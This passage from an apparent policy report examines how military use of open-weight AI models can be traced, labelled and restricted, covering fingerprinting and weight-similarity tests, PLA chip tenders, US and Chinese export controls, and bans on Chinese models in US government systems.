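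A cruder approach is to ask a model who made it. Cheung reports that Lee and colleagues, a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used tricks to get past the answers that Chinese models are trained to give about their identity. Qwen-Max then called itself Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 said that OpenAI had created it. This is weak evidence of deliberate copying, because the internet contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT and a model can learn to say such things from ordinary web pages.

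### Fingerprints and tests of descent

A fingerprint is a secret response the developer trains into the weights before release. The developer might teach a model to answer each of ten meaningless phrases with a particular word. If an unrelated model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each correct word, the chance of it getting three or more right would be about 1 in 8 million. The developer can run this test on any service that lets it enter the phrases.

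Fingerprints can survive ordinary fine-tuning, because training on military reports or medical questions does little to change a model's answers to meaningless phrases. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without making it noticeably worse, and found that they persisted after standard fine-tuning. But in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues deliberately defeated ten recent fingerprinting methods while keeping the models useful. A state that wanted to hide a model's origin would have the resources to do the same.

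Tests of whether one model was derived from another compare the weights themselves, and the developer does not have to prepare anything before release. One simple test treats a matrix from each model as a long vector and calculates the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, the size in LLaMA-13B, has about 26 million numbers, so the similarity between two independently trained models would typically be within a few ten-thousandths of zero. If fine-tuning changed the matrix by 1% of its length as a vector, the similarity to the original would still be above 0.999.

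Someone can disguise a copied model by reordering the units in each layer and rearranging the next layer to match. This moves the model's weights around without changing how it works. Better tests match up the units before comparing two models. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. Their tests still worked after extensive fine-tuning.

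These results are much stronger than any from a watermark or fingerprint, but the test requires the suspect model's weights. It also cannot detect distillation, because a student model learns only from the teacher's answers and has its own weights.

Every tracing method requires access to the model, which is impossible for outsiders when it runs on an isolated network. Meta cannot enter a secret phrase into ChatBIT, let alone examine its weights. Weapons recovered in war can provide that access, however. The Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia carried unencrypted code, and if its computer also held the detector's weights, examiners could compare them with the public versions of YOLO. A match would show that the detector was derived from a public model, which published accounts have not established. The absence of a match would prove little, since a workshop can train a small detector from scratch.

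### Labelling the underlying model

Another idea is to require suppliers to name the model in their product. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China observe that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Their report has a group of recommendations headed "Know What Is Running".

A useful label would name the original base model as well as the latest version, because a model called "DeepSeek-70B", for instance, may be built on Llama. The label could also include a hash, a short code calculated from the model file. A buyer can use the hash to confirm that a model is an exact copy, but changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. For a fine-tuned model, the buyer would therefore have to trust the supplier or test whether the model derives from the named base.

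Labels would help the Pentagon, which can demand the weights from a contractor and refuse to buy if the label is wrong, but they would do little to help a developer find out whether a foreign army uses its model. The PLA banned one of its DeepSeek suppliers for submitting falsified documents, so it might want labels for its own purchases, but it has no reason to show them to a developer such as Meta.

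### How military use has come to light

Outsiders have learned about military AI mostly from documents and people. The table covers the main cases, including some that involved no open-weight model.

| Case | What exposed it | Could the developer have seen it? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | The researchers' own paper | No |
| PLA projects with DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM | Tenders and contract notices | No, if the models run on military networks |
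| Unit 96941 and GPT-3.5 | The researchers' own paper | Yes |
| Genie | The Israeli army showed it to a reporter | No |
| Unit 8200's stored phone calls | Journalists and their sources | Microsoft hosted the files |
| Russian drones with onboard AI | Recovered hardware | No |
| APT28 and Qwen | Security researchers | No, but Hugging Face could |
| Copying by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Anthropic's monitoring | Yes, and it did |

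The table suggests that papers and tenders have revealed more about open-weight models in armies than any technical monitor has. But the best evidence that the models were actually used came from a reporter's visit, captured drones and an analysis of malware.

Hosted services have a better record of detecting and stopping military use than the table suggests. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five state-backed hacking groups. One was the Russian military unit APT28, which had asked OpenAI's models about satellite communications and radar imaging. The companies therefore found military use of a closed model through monitoring and could stop it at once.

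What becomes public also skews the comparison. Companies decide which cases to announce, and they may pass others quietly to governments. Intelligence agencies presumably know more about the PLA's models than Meta or researchers who publish their work.

Documents are also a weak source because armies control them. An army can take its tenders offline, and a military journal can stop naming the models its authors use. Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation could identify the teacher model in Unit 96941's project only because the unit named it.

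## Export rules and access to chips

Governments have some powers over AI models that developers lack. An export rule could stop a company from publishing a new model. Limits on chips can delay the training of the next model and make an existing one harder to run for many users at once. Bans on Chinese models in government work mostly change which model a contractor installs.

### Published weights under US law

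The US Commerce Department controls exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Its regulations do not cover unclassified software and technology that is "published", meaning that the public can get it and is free to pass it on. A company that posts weights for anyone to download and share therefore needs no export licence, even if the PLA downloads them. Llama 1 was less clear, because Meta officially gave it only to approved researchers.

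The export exemption for published weights does not cover help in using them. A separate rule forbids Americans to support Chinese military-intelligence bodies without a licence, even if they supply nothing that the export regulations control. Meta could therefore publish Llama, but its American engineers would need a licence to help a PLA intelligence unit fine-tune it.

The government could narrow the exemption, as it has done for encryption software. In the 1990s it treated posting encryption code on the internet as an export. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the Constitution protects source code as speech, though the government may still regulate it. Weights would be harder to defend as speech, because programmers read source code to exchange ideas but don't read weights that way.

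In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the first US export controls on model weights, as part of its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to most countries. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, about 1,300 times the estimate given earlier for LLaMA-13B. The Commerce Department exempted open-weight models because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so every strong open release would have narrowed the controls further.

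The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the framework and not enforce it. This changed little for open-weight models. By April 2026 members of Congress had proposed dozens of bills on AI chips and related technology, but Congress had passed none, according to McFaul and Bresnick. American companies, including Meta with Muse Spark Open in October 2026, have continued to publish weights, and the exemption still appears to protect them.

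### China's draft controls

China's government may soon have more say than the US government over what Chinese companies publish. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of banned and restricted exports (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Companies need a licence to export a restricted technology and cannot export a banned one.

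Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposed bans cover AI that generates and mutates malicious code, AI agents that serve national defence, and the core technology of large models trained on sensitive state data. AI that helps find software flaws would be restricted rather than banned.

The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so it would not affect the existing versions of Qwen or GLM. A ministry spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that companies making new AI technology open source would get licences automatically, in most cases as soon as they filed. This is a small burden, but under the American system publishing a model is enough to take it outside the rules. A Chinese company would apparently have to file before publishing a restricted technology,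 and the government could later make the licence harder to get.

During training, Z.ai rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws, which resembles the restricted category. If officials interpreted the ban on malicious code broadly, they could block a more capable successor.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that installing a restricted model overseas would count as an export, but access through a website, app or API would not. A spokesperson also excluded lightweight models that run on a user's own device. A foreign army could therefore need Beijing's approval to run a large restricted model on its own servers, but might not need it to run a small model on laptops.

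The public comment period closed on 15 November. Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies, including licences for use abroad and transfers of ownership. The announcement does not say whether a free public download counts as a licence for use abroad.

These controls would not restrict the PLA, because they apply only to technology leaving China. They could give it an advantage over foreign armies. AsiaOne mentions an earlier Reuters report that Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. If Beijing did that, the PLA could keep using the newest Qwen models while Russian and American contractors would be limited to older ones.

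### Chips in PLA tenders

US chip controls depend mainly on a score for a processor's speed, which is roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 15,840. The controls apply to chips that score 4,800 or more, and to some lower-scoring chips that do a lot of computing for their size. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay below these limits.

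| Chip | Approximate score | Memory | Memory speed per second | Military demand or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 80 GB | 3.35 terabytes | A PLA laboratory requested 16 in May 2025 |
| A100 | 4,990 | 40 or 80 GB | 1.6–2 terabytes | A PLA unit wanted to rent A100s or older V100s in July 2024 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 96 GB | 4 terabytes | A PLA tender requested a server with H20s in July 2025 |
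| Jetson AGX Orin | 1,100 | Up to 64 GB | 0.2 terabytes | Examiners found Jetson Orins, model not always known, in Russian drones |

McFaul and Bresnick found the three PLA requests. The laboratory wanted its H100s to run DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. At 16 bits per parameter, the two models need about 204 gigabytes of memory, which would fit on three H100s. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes. Full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model typically needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes, plus working memory. The laboratory may therefore have planned to retrain the models as well as run them, although it could have needed the extra chips for simulations.

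The tender for H20s was for a server to simulate a "demonstration and verification system", which McFaul and Bresnick think could help with modelling weapons, among many other tasks. The tender did not mention a language model.

The H20's low score greatly understates how useful it is for running a language model. To write a token for a single user, a processor has to read all the model's weights from memory. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits takes up 70 gigabytes, which limits an H100 to 48 tokens a second and an H20 to about 57. The H100 is far better for training and for serving many users at once, because it can do much more arithmetic each time it reads the weights. The US government blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, then said in July that it would allow them again. In December it made it possible for Nvidia to sell the faster H200 there under licence.

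The PLA unit that wanted A100 or V100 chips asked for 10 million core-hours of supercomputer time rather than the chips. An army that rents computing time does not import chips, so customs officers cannot stop it. To prevent such use, the supplier would have to find out who the customer was and what the work was for.

McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests made between 2023 and 2026 for advanced American-designed AI hardware, but they cannot say how widely the PLA uses it. Many other tenders required Chinese technology.

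### Whether chip limits slow the PLA

CSET's researchers argue that American chips help the PLA both when it uses them itself and when it adopts models that Chinese companies trained on them. Probasco and colleagues conclude that relaxing export controls would help China build military AI. McFaul and Bresnick consider chip limits worthwhile even if the PLA buys no American chips, because private companies train China's best models and anything that slows those companies will eventually slow the PLA.

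Nvidia disagrees, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. A spokesman told Reuters that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military, and that small quantities of old, second-hand products enable nothing new. Nvidia profits from sales to China, so it has a reason to play down the risk. The tenders show that some PLA units would rely on Nvidia's chips if they could get them, but not that the PLA needs them.

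Patent applications also suggest that the chips were useful to military researchers. Reuters found that the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the "Seven Sons", a group of universities with a history of defence research, had filed 35 applications mentioning the A100 and 15 mentioning Huawei's Ascend chips over the previous two years. This is weak evidence that the controls have failed, because the institutions could have bought the A100s before the United States banned their export in 2022.

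Chinese suppliers are moving towards Huawei. Cheung found that in 2025 the PLA made more use of contractors who claimed to use only Chinese hardware, though Reuters could not confirm this. McFaul and Bresnick mention reports that Zhipu trains models on Huawei chips, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba have committed to running more of their models on Chinese chips. A senior colonel at the National University of Defense Technology admitted that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

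The amount of computing a task needs is the best guide to whether chip limits will affect it. Fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model on 50 million tokens, as in the earlier example, would take under three hours on one H100 running at 40% of its top speed. A chip a tenth as fast would finish in a little over a day. By contrast, DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, an earlier chip designed for the Chinese market. A military laboratory with sixteen H800s would need about 20 years to do the same.

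The number of chips needed to run a model depends on how heavily it is used. Suppose 100,000 staff each ask 25 questions a day and each answer takes 2,600 tokens. That is 6.5 billion tokens a day, or about 75,000 a second. If a processor shared by many users generates 1,000 tokens a second, 75 processors could handle the average load. But if each person also had a program that queried the model every minute, those programs alone would need more than 4,000 processors. Chip limits will hardly affect an army that uses a chatbot to draft reports, but they could hold back one that wants AI agents to monitor every incoming message.

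CSET's indirect argument is therefore stronger than the direct one. Chip limits can delay new Chinese base models, and that delay would affect the PLA. However, the PLA can also download American open-weight models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese models. If limits slowed Chinese developers enough to erase that lead, the PLA would still have a capable American model, though not one as good as the Chinese models it would otherwise have had.

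### Jetson modules

The chips that guide drones are much harder to control than those used in data centres. An H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a data centre with 10,000 of them needs at least 7 megawatts for the processors alone. The cheapest developer kit for the Jetson Orin, a chip used in drones, has a list price of $249, and shops sell single units to students and hobbyists. Even the strongest Jetson Orin falls far below the main performance threshold for export controls on chips.

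The United States has restricted nearly all sales of electronics like these to Russia since 2022, but a reseller in another country can buy modules legally and send them on. A serial number on a recovered module might identify the first distributor, but not later buyers.

The quantities are small enough to hide. If Russia launched 1,500 V2U drones a month, the high end of the estimate reported in 2025, it would need 1,500 modules a month, which would cost less than $375,000 at $249 each. Smugglers charge more, but a small increase in price would not stop an army from buying them.

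Cutting off the supply of Jetsons might not stop the drones either. A common version of YOLOv5 needs about 16.5 billion operations to process one 640-pixel image, or roughly half a trillion a second at 30 images a second. The Chinese company Rockchip advertises 6 trillion operations a second for the AI part of its RK3588, a cheap processor for small computers. Engineers would have to convert the model and rewrite some software, and navigation would also need computing power. Losing access to Jetsons could delay production, but manufacturers would probably switch to another chip supplier.

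### Chinese models in American government work

American limits on using Chinese models are meant to protect the US government, not to weaken the PLA. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order telling civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek. It excludes national security systems, though a law passed in December 2025 already targeted DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private companies can still use the models.

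Agencies have 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception. The order is dated 24 July 2026, but the government published it on 20 October, and the notice does not specify which date starts the 60 days. If it is the July date, the deadline passed four weeks before publication.

Most of the risks DHS cites concern DeepSeek's own service, which collects users' data and stores it on servers in China. These risks do not apply to a copy of the weights on an agency's isolated server. DHS also warns that the models themselves may contain malware or other weaknesses, which is a better reason to ban downloaded copies. The House committees add that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

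The committees want to go further than DHS. Their November 2026 report recommends barring all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for waivers. It also recommends barring them from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. A pending bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would keep models from any "foreign adversary" country out of federal IT systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

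Such a ban would be hard to apply, because a contractor may not know which model its software contains. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified it. Replacing a model can also take time. DoorDash told the committees that it could switch most uses almost immediately, but that one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. The committees' chairmen compare the problem to Huawei's network equipment. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment, according to House Homeland Security Committee documents.

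Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which limits what American companies can supply to it but does not stop an American contractor from downloading Zhipu's GLM models.

The committees also recommend an initiative to build American open-weight models, so that companies have an alternative to Chinese ones. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill with a similar aim, which would also publicise the risks of Chinese models. Better American models would make a ban less of a burden for contractors, but they would also be available to the PLA.
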